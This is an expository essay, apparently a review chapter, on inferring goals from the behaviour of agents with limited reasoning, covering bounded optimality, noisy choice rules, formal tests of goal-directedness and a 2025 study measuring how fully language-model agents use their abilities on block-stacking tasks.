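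They avoid this regress by judging programs instead of actions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would have a higher expected utility in the environment it works in. Suppose the courier robot moves at one metre per second and its designers have three route-planning programs to choose from:

| Program | Thinking time | Route it finds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
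| Full search | 300 s | 590 m | 890 s |
| Quick search | 2 s | 620 m | 622 s |
| No search | 0 s | 700 m | 700 s |

The quick search is best, even though it finds a longer route than the full search. On a processor a hundred times faster, the full search would take 3 seconds and be the best of the three. A program also has to do well on average over all the robot's trips, so even a bounded-optimal robot may sometimes take a needless detour.

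Limits can also change which behaviour is rational. Russell and Subramanian describe a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players with unlimited reasoning play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. But Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that if the players are simple machines with few enough internal states, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. An observer who assumed unlimited reasoning might wrongly conclude from this cooperation that the players cared about each other.

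One objection to bounded optimality is that nobody can find the best program. There are more than 10^300 programs of 1,000 bits, and most useful programs are much longer. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, and they use an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. They also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would make it do at least as well, on hard enough problems, as the best program on the original machine.

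A defender can add that the robot doesn't have to find the best program, since its designers do that before it sets off. But an observer who uses this standard to predict the robot would still have to work out the best program for each goal it might have. She also has no guarantee that the designers succeeded.

Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, extends rational analysis, in which researchers work out the best way to achieve a system's supposed goal. In the extended version, a researcher also proposes a limited set of methods the mind might use, specifies the resources each one requires, and finds the one that best balances accuracy against resource use.

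Searching a small family is feasible, but the researcher has to choose the family and decide how much effort each operation takes the agent. If she makes these choices after seeing the behaviour, she can make nearly anything look optimal. For example, she could explain why the robot rolled past the recipient's door by assuming that reading nameplates takes it a lot of effort. She needs to estimate the effort from one set of observations and test the estimates on another.

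Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, tested whether a limit such as forgetfulness can be inferred from an agent's behaviour. Their simulated agent starts in a T-shaped maze, where it can look into a room at the bottom to see an object. It then has to reach the end of the crossbar that has the same object. At every step, each memory of seeing the object has a fixed probability of vanishing. Zhu and colleagues trained an agent to do as well as it could at each level of forgetfulness. With perfect memory, it looked once and went straight to the correct end. With a 40% chance of forgetting, it collected several sightings first, and with a 70% chance, it went back to check. With no memory, it guessed without looking.

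An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the agent with the 70% chance of forgetting was indecisive, or that it liked the room. Zhu and colleagues' program instead estimated how forgetful each agent was. After 100 steps its average error was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, although in one run it was slow to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6. But it only had to estimate one number, because it was given the maze, the reward and the way memories disappeared, whereas someone observing a courier robot usually wants to find out the reward.

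### Choosing better actions more often

Many researchers who infer goals from behaviour allow for mistakes without explaining them. They assume a noisy choice rule, under which the agent can take any action but takes better ones more often:

probability of an action = exp(β × value of the action) / sum over all available actions of exp(β × value)

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. With two actions, the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value between them.

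Suppose the robot values opening the door 1 unit of battery more than rolling on, and β is 1. It opens the door with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. If the difference in value is only 0.2 units but β is 5, their product is still 1, so the probability is the same. An engineer who sees the robot open the door on 73 of 100 trips therefore can't tell whether it cares a lot about deliveries and is prone to error, or cares a little and is less prone to error.

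She can find out by watching the robot make a choice whose value gap she already knows. If the robot can save 1 unit of battery by taking one of two otherwise identical corridors, it will take that corridor 73% of the time if β is 1 and over 99% of the time if β is 5. This works only if β is the same for corridors and doors.

The formula follows from a simple account of limited thinking. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes an agent that starts from default probabilities for its actions and incurs a penalty for departing from them. If the penalty is the usual information-theoretic distance from the defaults, divided by β, the agent does best by multiplying each default probability by exp(β × value) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Equal defaults give the noisy choice rule. If the robot rolls on 90% of the time by default, then with β at 1 and a gap of 1 in favor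 of opening the door, it will open the door only 23% of the time. An observer who didn't know about this default would conclude that the robot prefers not to deliver.

To infer a goal, the observer works out how likely the robot's actions would be under each possible goal, and multiplies that likelihood by how plausible the goal was beforehand. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the value of an action also depends on how much effort the rest of the journey would take from where the agent believes it is, so an observer can infer the agent's goals and beliefs together.

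Applying the rule can take a lot of computation. The value of turning left depends on the best plan that starts with a left turn, so the observer has to solve the planning problem for every goal. The rule also implies that an agent can evaluate every plan perfectly and then fail to choose the best one, which seems strange. And it treats mistakes as independent. If the robot has a 12% chance of taking a wrong turning, the chance that it takes the same wrong turning on ten mornings in a row is less than one in a billion. An observer who relied on the rule would soon conclude that the robot wanted to go that way, when it might just be bad at planning.

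### Planning only a few steps ahead

Suppose the robot is at a junction. The recipient is four steps to the left and the charger is two steps to the right. The robot turns right. Before it did so, the observer thought it equally likely that the robot wanted to deliver its parcel or to charge. What she should think now depends on her model of how it plans:

| Model of the robot | Chance of turning right if it wants to deliver | Chance of turning right if it wants to charge | Probability that it wants to deliver |
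|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy choice rule, β = 1 per step | 0.12 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Looks two steps ahead | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |

Under the noisy choice rule, each wrong turn adds two steps, one out and one back. A robot that looks only two steps ahead can't find the recipient in either direction, so if its goal is to deliver, it picks a direction at random.

Suppose the robot reaches the charger and rolls past it. If it plans perfectly, it can't have either goal. Under the noisy choice rule, charging is still the more likely goal, because it requires only one slip and delivery requires three. But a robot that looks two steps ahead and wants to charge would have seen the charger and stopped, so under that assumption delivery is the only one of the two goals left.

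The observer can also test whether the robot has a short horizon or is just careless. She tells it to make a delivery and moves the recipient closer. Under the noisy choice rule, a wrong turn always adds two steps, so the robot should turn correctly 88% of the time at any distance. If it looks two steps ahead, it should turn correctly half the time when the recipient is four steps away and every time when the recipient is two steps away.

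*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that infers goals in this way. The program assumes that an agent explores possible futures up to a random limit, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. With the paper's usual settings, the agent explores about 38 states on average each time it plans.

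Their program keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent acts, the program gives more weight to guesses that match what the agent has done, and extends a plan only when the plan runs out of steps. This avoids computing a complete plan for every goal in advance.

They tested the program on four tasks. One is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, the agent should fetch two more keys before opening the first door between it and the blue gem. Instead, it uses its only key on that door and can no longer reach the gem. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at several points in ten such journeys, six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. The program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the people's average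 judgements, compared with 0.51 for a program based on the noisy choice rule. That second program tended to treat backtracking as another mistake, while people took it as evidence of what the agent wanted.

The results for accuracy are more mixed than those for agreement with people. A quarter of the way through the journeys in the gem maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, against 44% for the noisy choice rule. Three quarters of the way through, the program was still at 74%, but the noisy choice rule had reached 80%, and it was ahead at that point in all four tasks. However, this version of the rule had an unfair advantage, because it was given advance information about which states each agent would visit. Without this information, it never did better than chance in the gem maze, because it couldn't finish computing the values. The case for bounded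 planners is strongest when the observer has to make an early judgement and can't solve every planning problem beforehand.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their program a list of at most twenty possible goals. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use no such list. A robot watches a person do a task one to three times. A model trained on images and text then proposes goals in the form of short computer programs, such as one that puts all the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. A planner scores each proposal by how rational the person's behaviour would be given that goal, allowing for imperfect strategies and movements. The model uses the scores to propose better goals.

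After one demonstration, the robot's success rate on new objects and layouts was 34 percentage points higher than that of similar systems without the planner's scoring. After three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher. But when the goal can be any program, many goals fit the same demonstration, so Zandonati and colleagues rely on the model's estimate of what people usually want. This is reasonable when interpreting a person putting away utensils, but would be riskier with a machine whose goals might be unlike ours.

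Other researchers try to infer an agent's limits when they already know its goal. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents that plan one, two or three steps ahead and pay to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree. In a tree two levels deep, all three kinds of agent were equally likely whatever the observer saw, so she could identify the right one only a third of the time. In a tree six levels deep, she could identify it 72% of the time from five attempts at the task. Similarly, an observer can't tell how far ahead the courier robot plans if she only sees it deliver parcels to the next office.

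### Betting on statements nobody has proved

The robot at the junction has limited foresight, but its beliefs about its map are ordinary. An agent can also be unsure what its own beliefs imply. The robot might not know, for example, whether its map contains a route under 600 metres long that passes all forty offices. Probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires the robot to be at least as sure of anything the map implies as it is of the map.

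*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a finite agent can meet. The agent's probabilities serve as prices in a market. A share in a statement eventually pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so if the agent gives the statement a probability of 0.5, anybody can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Trading continues day after day while a slow process proves more and more statements. Roughly, the agent meets the standard if no trader who works out trades efficiently can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently" means that the time needed to work out a day's trades is at most polynomial in the number of the day.

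Suppose the agent always prices a share in "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells the agent one share for each digit will make an average of 20 cents a share, forever. To avoid this, the agent has to lower its price to about 10 cents for distant digits, unless it has a way to work them out. Similarly, if a program always gives an even result, a trader who notices the pattern can profit until the agent's prices reflect it, which may happen long before anyone has calculated those results.

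The standard is related to Ramsey's view that beliefs are coherent only if no set of bets, however hard to find, is sure to win against them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only traders with limited time, which makes the standard possible to meet. They describe an algorithm that meets it and prove that its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit.

"Logical Induction" describes its own algorithm as impractical. The algorithm wastes resources, doesn't decide what to think about, and may take an extremely long time to show its good properties. An agent that meets the standard would also still meet it if we changed its prices, which represent its degrees of belief, on any finite number of days, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a finite time. So a week of foolish beliefs doesn't show that a robot falls short, and an observer can't use the standard to infer what the robot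 believes this week. The standard also places no restrictions on the robot's goals. Logical induction shows that a computer can meet a coherent standard for limited reasoners, but it does almost nothing to narrow down an agent's beliefs in practice.

### The cost of excusing failure

Any standard that a finite agent can meet has to excuse some failures. The more it excuses, the more goals it leaves open.

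*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by the most complex goals it can handle and the failure rate it is allowed on them, relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 90% of the time, an agent with an allowed failure rate of 20% has to succeed at least 72% of the time. It doesn't have to satisfy axioms like Savage's. The definition is for agents that receive their goals as instructions, but an observer can use the failure rate as a test for attributing goals.

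Suppose the courier robot ends up at the recipient's office on 60 of 100 trips, at the charger on 30 and in the kitchen on 10, and that a perfect robot could have reached any of these places every time:

| Allowed failure rate | Required success rate | Goals the robot could have |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | none of the three |
| 50% | 50% | delivering |
| 75% | 25% | delivering or charging |
| 95% | 5% | delivering, charging or visiting the kitchen |

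If the observer allows a failure rate of 100%, the robot could have any goal, including getting to places it has never been, but if she allows too low a rate, it has no goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' results show the same tendency. In the gem maze, their program ranked the true goal first 73% of the time when agents explored about 38 states before acting, 60% when they explored about 18, and 53% when they explored about 8. Guessing among the three gems would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the program assumed that every agent explored about 38 states. But the agents that explored the fewest states also behaved more randomly, and random behaviour is weak evidence for any goal. Accuracy rose to 90% when the agents had a better sense of distance in the maze than the program assumed.

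How much an allowance for mistakes weakens the evidence about a goal also depends on how specific the allowance is. The noisy choice rule allows for any mistake but weakens the evidence. A two-step horizon allows only for the mistakes that a short search would produce, so when the robot rolled past the charger, the observer could rule out charging as its goal. But she could do this only because she knew that it looked two steps ahead. If she may choose any account of its planning after seeing what it does, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies and every goal fits its behavior.

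She therefore has to measure the robot's limits on trips where she already knows its goal. She could order it to deliver parcels to people one to four steps from a junction, and note the distance at which it starts taking wrong turns. She could then use that distance to interpret trips it makes without an order. This works only if the robot plans equally far ahead on both kinds of trip. If it searches further for its charger than for a recipient, she would misinterpret its behaviour.

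## Formal tests of whether a system has goals

An observer who knows how far ahead the courier robot plans can work out which of several goals it is probably pursuing, assuming that it has a goal at all. A marble that rolls down the corridor also ends up somewhere, but nobody thinks it was trying to get there. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have proposed mathematical tests to distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't. Most of these tests draw on Dennett's intentional stance, and each has to include a rationality principle, because a goal can't be used to predict behavior without one.

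### Every policy is optimal for something

An obvious test is whether a system acts as if it were maximising some utility function. The triviality problem is that every system passes, because we can always choose a function that assigns the highest utility to whatever the system does, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's robot, or the same utility to every outcome.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, worked out how far the problem extends. They assume that an observer knows a system's whole policy and imagines an environment that takes in the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step, the environment also produces a signal for success or no success, which the system never sees. The rationality principle is to maximise the probability of achieving success at least once, so the observer's interpretation is permissible if no other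 policy would have a higher probability of doing so. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, because it represents what the system believes as well as what it wants.

Every policy has a permissible interpretation of this kind. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a policy is the *only* optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. For a robot that drives into the same wall every morning, we can imagine an environment in which any other action permanently removes its chance of success. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal. If the robot turns left 70% of the time, its chance of success is a weighted average of its chances if it always turned left and if it always turned right, so if the mixture is optimal, both fixed policies are optimal too.

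An observer therefore can't find agents by looking for optimal behaviour. Even the stricter test excludes only random behaviour, and a limited agent may have good reason to act randomly. Suppose a robot has to pass one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look the same and it has no memory. If it always turns or always goes straight, it fails every time. If it turns at each junction with a probability of one half, it succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best it can do.

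Under this construction, the beliefs attributed to a robot can also differ from what its evidence supports. Suppose the robot has two copies of a letter, and its goal is for the recipient to get at least one. It sends the first down a chute that works 90% of the time, but it can't tell whether the letter arrived. If it did, the recipient stays in her office. Otherwise she goes to reception to ask about it. The robot should take the second copy to reception, because at her office it could only give her a letter she already has. Judging only by what the robot has sensed, an observer would say it should be 90% sure that she is in her office. But the robot acts as if it were certain that the first letter got lost. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs value-laden filtering, and they prove that it always gives a permissible interpretation of an agent without cognitive limits.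 The observer can instead update the robot's beliefs in the ordinary way by changing its goal so that a second delivery doesn't count. So even within one framework, an observer can shift part of an explanation from beliefs to goals.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which permissible interpretation is better. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does. The other proposals have to exclude such explanations, or at least make them less attractive.

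### What a machine's internal states could mean

An observer can narrow down the interpretations by looking inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer knows how a machine's internal state changes with each input. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state, actions that affect it, sensor readings that give clues about it, and rewards. To interpret the machine as solving one, the observer assigns each internal state a belief about the hidden state. The machine must then satisfy two rationality principles. When a reading comes in, it must move to an internal state whose belief is exactly the one Bayes' theorem requires, and it must take the best action given that belief.

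Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0. The machine takes action 1, which makes the two hidden states equally likely, and then gets a reading that occurs 20% of the time in state 1 and 60% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of state 1 is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The machine's own arithmetic rule, 15 / (6 × number + 20) − 0.5, also gives 0.25.

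Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent, but not correct. A courier robot could therefore pass if it reasoned perfectly from a map of the wrong building. Because updating must be exact, a robot with the right map would fail if it rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, at least for the decision problem its designers had in mind.

These conditions are demanding only if the observer has to name the decision problem in advance. Otherwise, for any deterministic machine, she can imagine a hidden world that goes through the same states as the machine, and a reward for doing whatever the machine does in each state. The machine then tracks this world perfectly and always acts optimally. Looking inside a system therefore doesn't solve the triviality problem unless something also limits which goals the observer can attribute to it.

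### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, limit the goals by comparing two kinds of explanation. A device follows rules that link inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for it, with some fixed chance of a mistake at each step. The observer starts out thinking that either is equally likely and updates on what the system does:

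probability of an agent = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose the courier robot makes ten left-or-right turns and always takes the shorter way to office 214. The observer considers four offices as possible goals. She doesn't know how often the robot makes mistakes, so she averages over every rate from 0 to 1. If the robot's goal is 214, the probability of ten correct turns is 1/11, which she divides by four because she had no reason to expect 214 in particular. If the ten junctions all look different, a device needs a separate rule for each, and the probability that all ten rules happen to point towards 214 is 1/1,024. Ignoring the small contribution from the other offices, the probability that the robot is an agent is about 96%. But if the junctions look the same and every turn was a left, a device needs only one rule. The probability of the behaviour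 is then 1/11 for a device, and the probability that the robot is an agent is only 20%.

A goal devised to fit the behaviour exactly has no advantage over the corresponding set of rules. It would have to specify an action for every situation, which makes it just as unlikely before any behaviour is observed.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle in a small grid with four coloured balloons, which were the only goals they considered. They moved the triangle along paths of their own choosing:

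| Path | Result |
|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent, by about 100,000 to 1 |
| Round in circles for 25 steps | device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | device, with a probability of 92% |

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The method favoured a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Then it strongly favoured an agent. These results agree with common sense, but they come from paths that people drew to look purposeful or mechanical, not from systems with unknown goals. The results also depend on which goals are on the list. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but the list didn't include "avoid walls".

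Orseau and colleagues also consider a more general version, which includes every computable device and goal and gives shorter programs more weight. This brings back the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because a device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so it need only be a fixed number of bits longer than the description of an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that run slowly. But this penalty would count the time a device spends planning and not the time an agent does, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. In close cases, the result would depend on the size of that correction.

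### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe may be ideally placed to stop the water, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

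In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse was going right to get the cheese, it should start going left.

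The experimenter can also distinguish the mouse's ends from its means. Suppose she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the opposite way to the one it intends. A mouse that wants cheese should adapt to this too. But if she first arranges for the mouse to get the same amount of cheese wherever it stands, it should stop caring about the ice. That would show it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

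This test rules out the made-to-measure goal. A robot that gets points only for its own movements has no reason to change them when their effects change, so it fails. The test also excludes a dancing robot whose only aim is to make certain movements, although many people would say it has a goal.

A thermostat also fails the test, because if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is fixed and generally won't adapt. This is a reasonable way to describe where such a system's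 apparent purposes come from, but it is less helpful to someone who has only the finished system to examine.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, given several assumptions. The most important is their rationality principle, that every agent knows about every change and maximises expected utility after it. If an agent might not know about a change, a failed test is hard to interpret. If the courier robot keeps going to 214 after the recipient has moved, it may not have the goal of delivering parcels, or it may not know about the move.

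### Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a system only as an agent or not an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this classification with a score. They also point out that the earlier method depends on labelling some variables as rules for how the world works, such as how slippery the ice is. If an observer described the same mouse without these labels, the method would find no agent.

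Their score is the amount by which a utility function improves predictions of a system's actions compared with a uniform guess. The rationality principle is the noisy choice rule, with β set to whatever value predicts best:

score = maximum over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(action | situation) − log (1 / number of available actions)]

The sum is over the system's decisions and the average is over what it actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Because β can take any value, the result is the same whether a delivery counts for 1 or 1,000.

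Suppose the recipient is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a junction, and the robot can see which. These are the scores for the goal of reaching her:

| How often the robot turns towards her | Average log probability, best β | Average log probability, uniform guess | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| 80% | −0.500 | −0.693 | 0.193 |
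| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |

In the second row, the best-fitting rule gives a good turn a probability of 0.9, so the average log probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325. If the observer fixed β at 1 and valued a delivery at 1, the rule would give a good turn a probability of only 0.73, and the score would be 0.28. The best-fitting rule's score of 0.368 per turn adds up to 3.68 over ten turns, so the robot's behaviour is about 40 times as probable under the goal as under chance.

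The last row follows from the definition, though it may look like a mistake. A robot that avoids the recipient 90% of the time is as predictable as one that seeks her out equally often. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance.

The score avoids the triviality problem because the observer has to specify which variables the goal is about, and can leave out the system's own actions. A robot that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it reaches the recipient only half the time, so its score for reaching the recipient is 0. If utility functions over its own movements were allowed, it would score the maximum of 0.693, as would every other deterministic policy. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would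 tell us little. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for goals about variables it can't affect.

If the observer knows which variables matter but not which values of them the system prefers, she can search for the utility function that best predicts its behavior. This is easy for a variable with two values, such as whether the recipient gets the parcel. The utility function's scale and zero point don't matter, so the robot can only prefer delivery, prefer non-delivery or be indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues search with a neural network. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on how well that function predicts.

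They tested both versions on a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent has to cross from the top left corner to the top right. The squares between the two corners are a cliff, and on 30% of moves the wind blows the agent a square closer to it. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the top right corner, −10 for falling off the cliff and −1 for every other step. In one experiment, they raised the share of random actions the agent took from 10% to 80%. Its score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.001, and its score for the best reward the network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.1.

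In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four:

| Size of the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score still rises slightly for the largest goal. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicts its moves better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search did worse than the true reward, so it can miss a good answer.

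Perfect play scores 37.8, but an agent that acts randomly a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. The drop is probably this large because the noisy choice rule assigns low probability to costly mistakes, and this agent is as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour. The score therefore depends on how well an agent's mistakes fit the rule, as well as on how hard it pursues its goal.

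Unlike Kenton and colleagues' test, the score also can't separate ends from means. Suppose the robot can affect the recipient's mood only by delivering her parcel. MacDermott and colleagues prove that its score for delivery must then be at least as high as its score for her mood, even if her mood is its only goal. The score describes behaviour in the situations where the observer measured it, and it can be completely different in others. A thermostat that always heats a cold room gets the maximum score for keeping the room comfortable, although it wouldn't change its behaviour if somebody rewired the heater.

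### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits the model that somebody chose for it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples are weak objections. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so they say that wandering about looks the same as searching for cheese. But the mouse scores 0 whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That seems right, since nothing the mouse does there is evidence that it wants cheese.

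They have a better argument about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just something yellow. It might want to eat now or to stop another mouse from eating. Any of these descriptions could go into the formula, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to try.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the formula doesn't account for how the rest of the world responds to the agent's choices. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. Game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, and it would affect two courier robots competing for one lift. It doesn't show that the robots have no goals, though, and Rajcic and Søgaard say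 that being unable to measure goals isn't evidence that there are none.

They are no more optimistic about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a simple classifier may fail even if the information is there. They are criticising a 2024 method by Xu and Rivera, who looked at networks' activity while running rather than at their weights.

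The argument about description is the one that defenders of these measures have to answer. They can accept that the observer chooses the candidate goals but deny that this makes the result arbitrary. Everyone who calculates correctly from the same stated variables, goals and situations gets the same number. Dennett said much the same about real patterns, arguing that we choose whether to look for a pattern but don't decide how well it predicts.

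The observer can also choose situations in which two descriptions of a system's goal lead to different behaviour. Suppose the courier robot always turns towards office 214. While the recipient stays at her desk, the robot scores 0.693 both for reaching the office and for reaching her. The observer then arranges for her to be on the other side of the junction on half the trips. If the robot still goes to 214 every time, its score stays at 0.693 for reaching the office but falls to 0 for reaching the recipient. The observer has then learned something about the robot, despite having thought of both goals beforehand.

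Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They prefer to watch agents over time in realistic simulations, without deciding beforehand what the goals are. But observers must still choose which outcomes to record. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system strongly directed towards something nobody measured may get a misleadingly low score. If the courier robot were trying to stay near the warmest radiator, low scores for parcels, offices and people would not reveal that goal.

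## What has been found in language-model agents

A researcher who tests a language-model agent usually writes the task herself, so she knows which goal to test for. It is harder to tell why the agent does the task poorly. The agent may lack the ability to do better, or have the ability and not use it. MacDermott and colleagues' score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how well a goal predicts the agent's behavior.

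### Effort relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count an agent as goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent's abilities allow − random performance)

Suppose the courier robot would deliver 10 of 100 parcels by moving at random and 90 by making full use of its camera and planner, but it delivers 50. Its score is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5. A robot whose poor camera limits it to 50 parcels scores 1 if it delivers all 50. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated the robot's abilities.

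Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model can do on a task by splitting the task into parts and testing each part separately. Their tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test, it only reports the height of one block. They record the agent's errors on this test, add similar errors to the blocks' true heights in 10,000 simulations, and stack the two blocks that then look tallest in each. The average height of these towers is their estimate of what the model could have achieved if it had measured as carefully in the larger task as it did in the smaller one.

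Another task is to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The problem is NP-complete in general, but five blocks allow only 15 divisions. In a harder version, the agent also has to build the towers while the program replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with unknown heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three companies have since released much stronger models, so the scores describe the agents of early 2025. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

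Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Its three highest readings were 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm. No block was taller than 10 cm, so the last reading was at least 1.3 cm too high. If two blocks are both 10 cm tall, the difference between single readings of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cm. The 0.12 cm difference between the first two readings was therefore almost no evidence of which block was taller. Averaging sixteen measurements of each block would have cut that standard deviation to about 0.35 cm.

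The scores don't depend only on performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when told what to build, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but did about as well as their abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the tallest-tower task, and told it in another that its answer didn't matter. It did slightly better with the first instruction and worse with the second, but even the encouraged model stayed well below what it could have achieved.

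### What a low score leaves open

A model that takes too few measurements may also be pursuing another goal. Developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and each extra measurement lengthens the conversation. If the model is pursuing both brevity and a tall tower, stopping after one measurement could be a sensible compromise. The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

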